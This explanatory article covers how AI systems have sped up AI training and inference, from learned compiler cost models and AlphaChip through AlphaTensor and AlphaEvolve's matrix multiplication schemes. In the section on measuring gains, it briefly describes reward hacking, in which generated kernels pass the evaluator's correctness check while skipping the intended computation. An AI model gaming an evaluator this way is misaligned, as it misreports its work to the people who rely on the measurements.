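# Early cases of AI systems making AI training and inference more efficient

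## What sets the cost of training and running an AI model

Since about 2017, engineers have used AI systems to speed up the software and hardware that AI runs on. Learned programs have tuned compilers and placed components on chips, search systems have found new ways to multiply matrices, and language models have written code for graphics processors. The usual aim is to save time on expensive chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch, assumes that renting one NVIDIA H100 chip costs $2 an hour, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. How much a faster piece of code saves depends on how much of the total running time that code took.

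### Training and inference

A neural network is a long series of calculations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To train the model, the developer runs text through it, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model, which produces its answer one token at a time. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time someone uses the model. According to Erdil, the accumulated cost of inference has grown to match the cost of training, and in some cases to exceed it.

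Training and running a model both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a list of several thousand numbers represents each token, and a layer transforms that list by multiplying it by a matrix, or rectangular grid, of parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so inference takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training takes about six. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) derive the difference in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of their online textbook. After the forward pass, training needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the parameters and one to find how it depends on the layer's inputs. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 48 billion operations for each token of training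 text, and 16 billion for each token it later reads or writes.

The other large part of the computation is attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares each query with the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values. Comparing and averaging are also matrix multiplications, but the arithmetic they require grows with the square of the text's length. Austin and colleagues estimate that the ratio of attention arithmetic to all other arithmetic in training is T/8D, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. When D is about 8,000, attention accounts for most of the arithmetic only in texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. During inference, attention can add noticeably to running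 time at much shorter lengths. *SLIM* (2026) reports that in measurements on Mistral-7B, a small open model, attention's share of generation time rises steadily as the text grows.

Mai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ave*, report that matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks) together account for up to 90% of chip time in language-model inference. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) reports that matrix multiplications took nearly all the time in older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, while newer designs spend a substantial part of their time preparing and routing data.

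### Accelerators, kernels and memory

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are the main examples. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. It runs as thousands of parallel threads, each computing a small part of the result.

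Fetching data for those threads is often slower than computing with it. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes the A100, a GPU with 108 processing units, a 40-megabyte cache on the chip and 80 gigabytes of main memory beside it. The model is kept in main memory, which is slow to reach, because the faster on-chip memory has room for only a tiny piece of the model at a time.

The H100's main memory is slow only relative to its arithmetic units. It delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, while the arithmetic units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, according to *All About Rooflines*, another chapter by Austin and colleagues. That is roughly 295 operations per byte. A kernel that performs more operations per byte than this is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic sets its running time. A kernel that performs fewer is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units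 are idle while data arrives.

The same operation can be compute-bound or memory-bound, depending on how many inputs the chip processes together. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs on the V100, an older GPU whose threshold is at most 139 operations per byte. When the layer processes 512 inputs together, it performs 315 operations per byte and is compute-bound. With a single input, it performs one operation per byte and is heavily memory-bound. The chip has to fetch all the layer's parameters either way, but in the first case it uses each one 512 times.

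Erdil turns this into a formula for the time a model takes to generate a token, in the simple case of one chip and short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests served together and C the chip's arithmetic speed. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter on an H100, reading the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a single request takes 0.016 milliseconds. The two times become equal at about 295 simultaneous requests. Up to that point, a provider can add requests with almost no extra chip time, and a kernel with faster arithmetic would save no time.

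### Tiling and fusion

One of two basic ways to work around slow memory is tiling, which splits a large matrix operation into blocks that fit in fast memory. The chip can then use each number several times before discarding it.

The top-left entry of the product of two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B, is calculated from the first row of A and the first column of B. If the row is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the column is 5, 6, 7, 8, the entry is 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. A naive kernel fetches those eight numbers from slow memory, computes the entry, and then fetches all eight numbers for the next entry, including any it has already used. Computing all 16 entries this way takes 128 fetches, although A and B contain only 32 numbers in total.

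Now cut the product into four blocks of 2 × 2. For the top-left block the kernel fetches the first two rows of A and the first two columns of B, 16 numbers in all, and computes four entries from them. Four blocks need 64 fetches, half as many as before, for the same arithmetic and the same answer. Blocks of 128 × 128 in a large matrix cut the fetches by a factor of 128. (Whole rows of a large matrix would overflow fast memory, so the kernel loads them piece by piece and keeps running totals.)

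Larger blocks, or tiles, reuse data better but leave fewer tiles to divide among the processing units. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example on the A100 with tiles of 256 × 128. A result of 2,304 × 1,536 numbers divides into exactly 108 tiles, one for each processing unit. Adding eight columns raises the count to 117. The nine extra tiles need a second round that lasts nearly as long as the first, so the running time roughly doubles for half a percent more work. Such jumps make the best settings hard to work out on paper, but they are fairly easy to find by trial and timing, which helps explain why people applied automated search to kernels.

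The second remedy, fusion, merges several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results do not have to travel to slow memory and back. In *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), Horace He, an engineer on the programming framework PyTorch, gives the example of taking the cosine of every number in a list, then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels would each read and write the whole list, while a fused kernel reads and writes it only once, so it runs about twice as fast. The fused kernel takes almost exactly as long as a single cosine would, because nearly all the time is spent moving data.

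Small operations of this sort take up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. In BERT, an early transformer, everything other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2% of the operations, but the chip performed the two main groups of these at 1/250 and 1/700 of its rate for matrix multiplication.

FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, combines both remedies. A naive attention kernel writes out a table that scores every token against every other. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table holds more than a billion numbers. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that FlashAttention never stores this table because it works through the keys in tiles and updates a running result. This moves the bottleneck from memory to arithmetic.

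### The layers at which time can be saved

Kernels are one of several layers, which the table lists from the mathematics at the top to the plan for a whole training run at the bottom.

| Layer | What engineers can change | An example of a saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical algorithm | The operations a calculation requires | Multiplying two matrices with fewer multiplications |
| Kernel | How one operation runs on one chip | A better tile size |
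| Compiler | How software translates a whole model into kernels | Automatic fusion |
| Chip design | The hardware itself | A better arrangement of the components |
| Job scheduling | Which machines run which jobs, and when | Fewer machines standing partly idle |
| Training recipe | What the training run computes | The same model quality after fewer steps |

The layers depend on one another. An algorithm that needs fewer multiplications does little to speed up a memory-bound operation. Chip designers try to supply just enough arithmetic, bandwidth and memory for current algorithms, which Austin and colleagues call the inverse of the programmer's problem. Changing the training recipe changes the resulting model, so researchers need to check separately that the model is as good before counting a shorter run as a saving. Kernels that store numbers with fewer digits to move fewer bytes raise a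 similar concern, and this shortcut later caused problems for benchmarks.

### Measuring a gain

Speedup is the running time of the existing code (the baseline) divided by the running time of the new code. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds where the baseline took 10 has a speedup of 2x, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. To average speedups over several tasks, researchers usually take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups. A 2x gain and a 0.5x loss then average to 1x, where an ordinary average would give 1.25x. Slowdowns are common. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote low-level code for 59 kernel tasks. The geometric mean speedup was 0.40x, meaning that its kernels typically took two and a half times as long as the baseline.

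A percentage speedup can be read in two ways. In May 2025, Google reported that a kernel used to train its Gemini models had become 23% faster. This could mean that its speed rose by 23%, so that a 100-minute job would now take about 81 minutes. It could also mean that the time fell by 23%, to 77 minutes, which is a 1.30x speedup.

The choice of baseline can matter more than either reading. Three are usual:

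- PyTorch run directly executes a model one operation at a time. It cannot fuse operations, because it does not know what comes next.
- Compiled PyTorch looks at a longer stretch of the program first and fuses what it can. The host who introduced Horace He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* put the gain at two to four times, for one added line of code.
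- Vendor libraries contain kernels that the chip's maker has tuned by hand. NVIDIA's cuBLAS covers matrix multiplication and chooses among several tile sizes by a built-in rule; its cuDNN library includes attention.

PyTorch calls cuBLAS for matrix products, so even without the compiler it is a demanding baseline for a single large multiplication. It is a weak baseline for a chain of small operations, where the compiler alone might match a 3x speedup. Expert baselines also vary in strength. Chen and colleagues report that an attention kernel developed by an AI agent beat cuDNN by up to 3.5% and the open-source FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%.

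When an AI system searches for fast code, a program called the evaluator checks each candidate's output and times it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test like this without doing the task it was meant to measure. For kernels, Hari and colleagues describe it as code that passes the correctness check but skips the intended computation.

Speeding up one kernel speeds up the whole run by a smaller factor. The IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. He thought better design might cut that by a factor of two, or conceivably three. Even then, the whole could run at most five to seven times faster, however fast the rest became.

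Amdahl gave no formula, but the modern one takes only a few steps. Let a whole run take one unit of time, and let one part of it take the fraction f. The rest takes 1 − f. If the part becomes s times faster, it now takes f/s, and the new total is 1 − f + f/s. Subtract that from the original one unit:

time saved = f − f/s = f(1 − 1/s)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5% of a run's time (f = 0.05, s = 2) shortens the run by 2.5%. Making the kernel infinitely fast would shorten it by 5%.

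| Share of the run | Part becomes 1.1x as fast | 2x as fast | 100x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% saved | 2.5% saved | 5.0% saved |
| 25% | 2.3% saved | 12.5% saved | 24.8% saved |
| 90% | 8.2% saved | 45% saved | 89.1% saved |

A 10% improvement to the operations that take up 90% of the running time saves more time than a hundredfold improvement to a kernel that takes up 5%.

The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. In large training runs, the chips compute and exchange data at the same time, so a faster kernel may only lengthen the wait for the network. This overlap also changes how long a kernel takes. *Chopper* (2025), a study of language-model training on GPUs, found that two identical normalisation steps took different times within the same backward pass, mainly because of overlap with communication between the chips.

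## 2017 to 2023: learned compilers and chip layouts

The earliest of these systems were built several years before language models could write useful code. They learned to predict how fast a program would run, or to decide where to put the parts of a model or a chip, choosing among options that people had defined in advance.

### Learning to predict running time

A compiler has to pick more than a tile size for each operation. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018), which describes an open-source compiler, gives the example of multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The plain program has three nested loops: one over the rows of the result, one over its columns, and one over the products that add up to each entry. Cutting each loop into steps of eight gives six loops. The outer three move from block to block, and the inner three do the arithmetic within a block. The compiler can also reorder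 the loops, copy some data into fast memory and divide the work among threads in different ways.

One complete set of these choices is called a schedule. A single GPU operation can have billions of schedules, which all compute the same result at different speeds. At one second per test, timing a billion of them would take 32 years. Engineers could write a formula to estimate the running time instead, but they would need a new one for every type of chip. TVM uses a learned cost model, which is a small machine-learning model trained on measured running times. The search goes as follows:

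1. The compiler generates some random schedules and times them on the chip.
2. It trains the cost model on the results. The model's inputs are facts about each program, such as how often each loop reads from memory and how often it reuses what it has read.
3. It makes small random changes to many schedules at once and asks the cost model for the new running times. It keeps a change that lowers the predicted time and usually rejects one that raises it. (This method is simulated annealing. Accepting an occasional bad step helps it escape dead ends.)
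4. It times the most promising schedules on the chip, along with a few random ones.
5. It retrains the cost model on the enlarged data and returns to step 3.

A prediction takes 0.67 milliseconds on average, thousands of times less than a real measurement.

The cost model only has to put programs in the right order, since the chip will time the best ones anyway. In a companion paper, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, therefore trained it on pairs of programs, with this penalty for each pair:

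penalty = log(1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the gap between the two predictions, positive if they put the faster program first and negative if they do not. The loss is 0.05 when d is 3 and 3.05 when d is -3. In tests on convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks at the time, the search found kernels twice as fast as those found by random search.

On an NVIDIA Titan X GPU, TVM ran whole networks 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as existing frameworks, most of which relied on NVIDIA's own libraries. The 3.8x speedup came from a network with an unusually shaped convolution that cuDNN handled poorly. Learning accounts for only part of these speedups, because some of the gain came from fusing operations, which TVM did by fixed rules.

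TVM builds every schedule from steps that preserve the program's logic, so its search could optimize for speed without checking whether a fast candidate had skipped the computation. Systems in which a language model writes the code freely lack this protection.

Engineers still set the limits of TVM's search. For each kind of operation, they wrote a template that fixed the program's structure and left blanks for numbers such as the tile size. TVM had more than 15,000 lines of these templates when *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for them. Ansor starts from the mathematical definition of a calculation and applies a few general rules, such as tiling any operation that reuses a lot of data. This usually produces fewer than ten outline programs. Ansor then fills in the numbers at random and improves the programs by evolutionary search, which builds each new generation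 from the best of the last.

A mutation might halve one tile size and double another, which leaves the loop's total length unchanged and the program valid. Ansor can also combine two programs, handling some operations as the first does and the rest as the second does. The cost model compares tens of thousands of candidates in seconds, and Ansor times only the best ones on the chip.

Ansor also uses the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to divide up its search time. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, has 29 distinct parts to tune. Ansor works first on the parts that look most likely to shorten the network's total running time, and moves on from a part when further tuning stops helping. Compared with the best existing alternatives, it sped up networks by up to 3.8x on an Intel processor, 2.6x on an ARM processor and 1.7x on an NVIDIA GPU. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) reports results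 comparable to Ansor's with a tenth as many measurements during the search.

### Google's tuner and its 2% saving

Google's compiler for TPUs, XLA, already had a strong hand-written formula for choosing tile sizes. For each possible size, the formula estimated the time needed to move the data and the time needed to compute, and took the larger of the two. XLA then picked the size with the lowest estimate. Google also had an autotuner, which tried different compiler settings on real chips and had made some production models up to 25% faster than they were with XLA's default settings. However, a kernel could have as many as 500,000 valid tile sizes, and a whole program could have up to 2^40,000 ways of fusing its operations.

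In *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to replace many of these trials. The network treats a kernel as a graph whose points are operations and whose lines show where data flows. It computes a list of numbers for each operation, mixes in information from neighbouring operations, and combines the lists into one estimate for the kernel. The training data came from 104 programs and included 25 million timed examples of tile sizes.

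The network was only slightly better than the formula at choosing tiles. On programs held out at random, its choices ran 3.7% slower than the best possible ones on average, compared with 6.1% for the formula. On programs picked because they differed from the training data, the formula did better, at 2.3% compared with 6.3% for the network. When each method picked ten tile sizes per kernel for timing on a real TPU, the results were within 1 to 3% of each other.

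The learned model did much better on fusion, where its estimates of running time were off by 4.5% on average, compared with 31.1% for the formula, which engineers had not designed for that job. With an hour of predictions on ordinary processors, the tuner needed one minute on a TPU to match the results it had previously reached in ten.

*TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google ran its tile-size tuner every day on the kernels that used the most TPU time. This saved about 2% of all TPU compute time, which would be equivalent to freeing 2,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Because the 2% is a share of the total, it needs no discount for Amdahl's law. The saving comes from the whole tuner, including the timing on real chips. The learned model contributed by cutting the search time by a factor of about 20.

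Tuning decisions that affect a whole program gave larger gains on individual models. One such decision is whether the chip stores a matrix's numbers row by row or column by column. An operation may run fastest with one order while the next needs the other, so the compiler has to insert a copying step between them. *Advancements in machine learning for machine learning* (Phothilimthana and Perozzi, 2023) reports speedups of up to 32% from better choices of this kind. The abstract of an invited talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives an average speedup of only 5% across 150 models, with a maximum of 2.4x.

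Google has since extended the approach to jobs that account for about 70% of the time its TPUs spend on training each day. *CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tuning system, which engineers developed and ran over five years, although not every job uses the settings it finds. Cano and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on tuning saves between $8 and $30. About 80% of the savings come from settings that affect whole programs and 20% from tile sizes. To avoid occupying thousands of chips for a test, the system runs a large job on one chip with communication between chips removed, then adds communication times predicted by machine learning. Its average error on four types of TPU was between 2% and 4.8%.

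Even these restricted changes can affect a model's quality. A different tile size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects rounding. In one case, a single tile change caused a 2% loss of accuracy, and four changes together caused a 20% loss. Users have opted out of the system for jobs that make up about a fifth of training time, mainly because they worry about numerical stability.

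In May 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel used to train Gemini.

### Placing operations, then circuits

A model too large or slow for one chip has to be divided among several, which means deciding which chip runs each operation. Putting two operations on different chips lets them run at the same time but may force the chips to exchange more data. In 2017, engineers usually decided this by experience and rules of thumb.

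Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to choose which device runs each operation in an AI model. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn a higher score, called the reward, become more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the network reads a list of operations, with the type, output size and connections of each, and names a device for each in turn. The system then runs the model with that arrangement, and a shorter running time earns a higher reward. The arrangements it found beat those from expert rules and conventional algorithms on an image-recognition network, a language model and a translation model. Unlike TVM's search, the system had no cost model to reduce the number of real runs.

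In *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) pointed out that chip design poses a similar problem, since both tasks involve assigning the parts of a connected graph to limited resources. A section of a chip, called a block, contains large components called macros, mostly memory, and a far greater number of tiny logic cells. Long wires between these components use more power and slow down signals, so designers try to keep the wires short without crowding too many into one area.

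Google's method appeared in Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. Google later named it AlphaChip. It places one macro at a time, as if playing a board game:

- The state is the list of components and their connections, the positions of the macros already on the board, and the macro to place next.
- The action is to choose a square on a grid for that macro.
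- The reward is zero until the last macro is in place. A conventional algorithm then positions the logic cells, and the system scores the complete layout.

The score is

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count against a layout. These are quick estimates, because a full analysis with commercial software takes far too long to repeat thousands of times. A layout can therefore score well and still turn out worse in the full analysis.

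The researchers first trained the system on up to 20 blocks from earlier TPUs, then trained it further on the new block. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, performance and area, a task that could take the engineers months. Google used the method for its next TPU.

In September 2024, Google DeepMind said that AlphaChip had contributed to three TPU generations. It laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, the sixth generation. Average wire length was 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% lower, respectively, than in layouts by Google's engineers. Shorter wires help with power and timing, but these percentages cover only the blocks AlphaChip laid out and cannot be converted directly into a saving on training. AlphaChip arranged existing circuits, whereas AlphaEvolve later proposed a change to a TPU circuit.

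### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other chip-design researchers questioned whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the gains, and whether older methods would have done as well. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the code that Google had released, after rebuilding some missing parts. They compared it with simulated annealing, a commercial tool from Cadence, and layouts by human experts. Simulated annealing generally scored better on Google's own measure, and the Cadence tool generally produced shorter wires. They also found that Google's code benefited from starting positions supplied by commercial software, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear.

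Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, made a broader case in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that outsiders could not reproduce the paper's results because its data were private, and that the paper did not compare its method with commercial tools or a well-tuned version of simulated annealing. He judged the method slower and worse than the alternatives.

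Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which the system was supposed to learn by practicing on earlier blocks. They also said that the team had used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and relied on older chip technology.

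The objection about pre-training is serious, since learning from past designs is the method's main claimed advantage over simulated annealing, which starts afresh each time. But the critics had some reason to omit pre-training. Google stated in its instructions for the released code that training from scratch had matched or beaten the published results on a public test block, and it did not release a pre-trained version until 2024. As for the difference in computing power, more computation might well have improved AlphaChip's layouts, but a method that needs so much more of it should have to beat rivals given a similar amount.

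*Nature* added a note in 2023 warning readers that the paper's claims were in question. Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany the paper. In September 2024, the journal removed its warning and published an addendum from the authors with more detail on the method.

Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for production. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning beats the best alternatives, because the published TPU figures compare AlphaChip with Google's engineers. A fair test would give each method the same modern blocks and the same computing budget, and let AlphaChip pre-train on a large set of earlier designs. The TPU blocks that Google used are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat its comparison.

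## 2022 to 2025: matrix multiplication algorithms found by AI

In 2022, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published a system that searched for ways to multiply two matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. This changes the calculation itself, whereas compilers and tuners change only how a chip carries it out. A second DeepMind system improved on some of the results in 2025. Both systems built on a 1969 discovery by the German mathematician Volker Strassen.

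### Strassen's seven multiplications

Take two 2 × 2 matrices. A has a1 and a2 in its top row and a3 and a4 in its bottom row, and the entries of B and of the product C follow the same numbering. The ordinary method computes the top-left entry as c1 = a1×b1 + a2×b3. Each of the other three entries also takes two multiplications, which makes eight in all. Strassen's scheme takes seven. Each one multiplies a factor made from entries of A by a factor made from entries of B, and the rest is adding and subtracting the results:

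| Product | Factor from A | Factor from B | Added to | Subtracted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | a1 + a4 | b1 + b4 | c1 and c4 | none |
| m2 | a3 + a4 | b1 | c3 | c4 |
| m3 | a1 | b2 − b4 | c2 and c4 | none |
| m4 | a4 | b3 − b1 | c1 and c3 | none |
| m5 | a1 + a2 | b4 | c2 | c1 |
| m6 | a3 − a1 | b1 + b2 | c4 | none |
| m7 | a2 − a4 | b3 + b4 | c1 | none |

The top-left entry, for example, is m1 + m4 − m5 + m7.

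If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as 1×5 + 2×7.

The scheme isn't worthwhile for single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. It becomes worthwhile when a1, a2 and the rest are large matrices, or blocks. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, but the scheme still works because it always keeps the A factor on the left and the B factor on the right. For example, two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices each divide into four 4,096 × 4,096 blocks. Multiplying two such blocks takes about 137 billion operations, while adding them takes about 17 million. Strassen's scheme therefore saves about 137 billion operations by avoiding one block multiplication, and its 14 extra additions and subtractions take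 about 0.2 billion.

Strassen's scheme also works recursively. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so the scheme needs seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. Each further doubling of the matrix's width and height multiplies the count by seven instead of eight. For N × N matrices, the number of multiplications therefore grows as N^2.807 instead of N^3.

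A scheme that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications gives an exponent of log_n(R), the power to which n must be raised to get R. Saving even one multiplication in a small case lowers the exponent for matrices of every size.

### Tensor rank

The search for such schemes is equivalent to a problem about tensors, which are grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) represents the multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. One axis lists the entries of A, another those of B and the third those of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is one of the terms added to get its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. The cube has eight 1s, one for each product in the ordinary method.

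Each multiplication in a scheme also defines a cube, by way of three lists. The list u gives the amount of each entry of A in the left factor, v does the same for B, and w gives the amount of the result that goes into each entry of C. The number in cell (i, j, k) is u_i × v_j × w_k. For m3 = a1 × (b2 − b4), which Strassen adds to c2 and c4, the lists are

u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1), w = (0, 1, 0, 1)

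This cube has four nonzero cells. One correctly adds a1×b2 to c2. The other three are errors that add a1×b2 to c4, subtract a1×b4 from c2, and subtract a1×b4 from c4. These are canceled by m6, m5 and m1, respectively.

A scheme is correct if its cubes add up exactly to the target cube. The smallest number of cubes that can do this is called the rank of the tensor, and it equals the smallest number of multiplications such a scheme can use. Finding the rank is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The rank is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known scheme, from 1976, uses 23 multiplications.

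### AlphaTensor's game

DeepMind's 2022 system, AlphaTensor, treats the search as a game for one player:

- The board is a tensor, which starts as the target.
- A move consists of choosing three lists u, v and w, with entries such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The system then subtracts the cube they define from the board.
- Every move costs one point.
- The game ends when every cell is zero or when the player reaches a limit on moves. In the second case the player loses more points, based on an upper estimate of the rank of what is left.

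If the board reaches all zeros, the subtracted cubes must add up to the target, so the scheme is provably correct. AlphaTensor therefore could not earn a good score with an incorrect scheme.

The game is hard because most matrix sizes allow more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how many more moves are needed to finish the game, and a search looks ahead from the best suggestions.

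The network learned partly from its own games and partly from 5 million invented puzzles with known answers. Breaking a tensor into a few cubes is difficult, so the researchers worked backwards, building cubes from random lists and adding them up to make each puzzle. One network learned every size up to 5 × 5 in about a week of training. Before each game, the system also rewrote the target in randomly chosen coordinates. This leaves the rank unchanged, so a solution in any coordinates gives a usable scheme.

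AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. It therefore doesn't work for neural networks, which compute with fractions.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different schemes for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer. It reduced the number for some rectangular matrices, for example from 80 to 76 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix. Fawzi and colleagues combined small schemes to improve the record for more than 70 sizes up to 12 × 12.

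The researchers also applied AlphaTensor to skew-symmetric matrices, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They found a pattern in its solutions for small matrices, extended it to every size, and proved that the resulting algorithm is correct. The algorithm multiplies such a matrix by a list of n numbers using about n²/2 multiplications, while the previous method needed about n².

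### Schemes tuned to one chip

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded AlphaTensor for finding fast schemes. Whenever a game ended in a correct scheme, the system compiled it, ran it on a chip and lowered the score according to the running time. The test was to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks of 2,048 × 2,048. The scheme specified how to combine the blocks, and the chip's standard software multiplied them.

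Fawzi and colleagues tuned one scheme for NVIDIA's V100 GPU and another for Google's TPU v2, and also timed both on larger matrices. The table shows the speedups over standard multiplication, which on the GPU was NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.

| Matrix size | V100: Strassen applied twice | V100: AlphaTensor | TPU v2: Strassen applied twice | TPU v2: AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
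| 12,288 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

These gains are over a strong baseline, but much of the improvement comes from Strassen's algorithm. On the largest matrices, it alone accounted for 21.3 of the 23.9 points gained on the GPU. Across all the sizes tested, AlphaTensor added between 2.6 and 5.5 points to Strassen's gains.

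The tuned schemes use as many multiplications as Strassen's algorithm and more additions, but the extra speedup came from Google's XLA compiler being able to fuse those additions more efficiently. When the researchers ran each scheme on the chip it was not tuned for, the gain fell below 5%.

If additions took no time, using 49 block products instead of 64 would make the multiplication 31% faster. AlphaTensor's schemes achieved at most about a third of that speedup at the matrix size they were tuned for.

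### AlphaEvolve and the 48th multiplication

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best with an evaluator. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) gave the system a program that searches for matrix multiplication schemes and had it improve the search, rather than asking it to write the schemes directly.

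The starting program used a standard method, which picks a number of multiplications, fills the lists u, v and w with random numbers, and measures how far the sum of their cubes is from the target. It then adjusts the numbers little by little to reduce the difference, much as training adjusts the parameters of a neural network. The result is approximate, so the evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number. If the cubes made from the rounded lists add up to the target, the scheme is exact.

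The evaluator ran each new version of the program on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. It scored the version on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The paper shows a sequence of 15 changes that AlphaEvolve made to the search. After these changes, the program added random noise to the numbers to keep the search from settling too early, and sometimes replaced entries with random values. It also penalised entries that were far from a whole or half number, and increased this penalty during the run.

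The evolved searches beat the best known count for 14 sizes:

| Matrices | Ordinary method | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 64 | 52 | 51 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 72 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 96 | 75 | 74 |
| 3×5 by 5×6 | 90 | 70 | 68 |
| 3×5 by 5×7 | 105 | 82 | 80 |
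| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 80 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×4 by 4×7 | 112 | 87 | 85 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 128 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |

Each improvement saves one to three multiplications. For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records of 23 and 93 multiplications.

The 4 × 4 result attracted the most attention because 49 multiplications had been the lowest known count since Strassen for every number system that contains the ordinary whole numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. AlphaTensor's list of permitted entries had excluded them, and Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a fixed list could miss efficient schemes.

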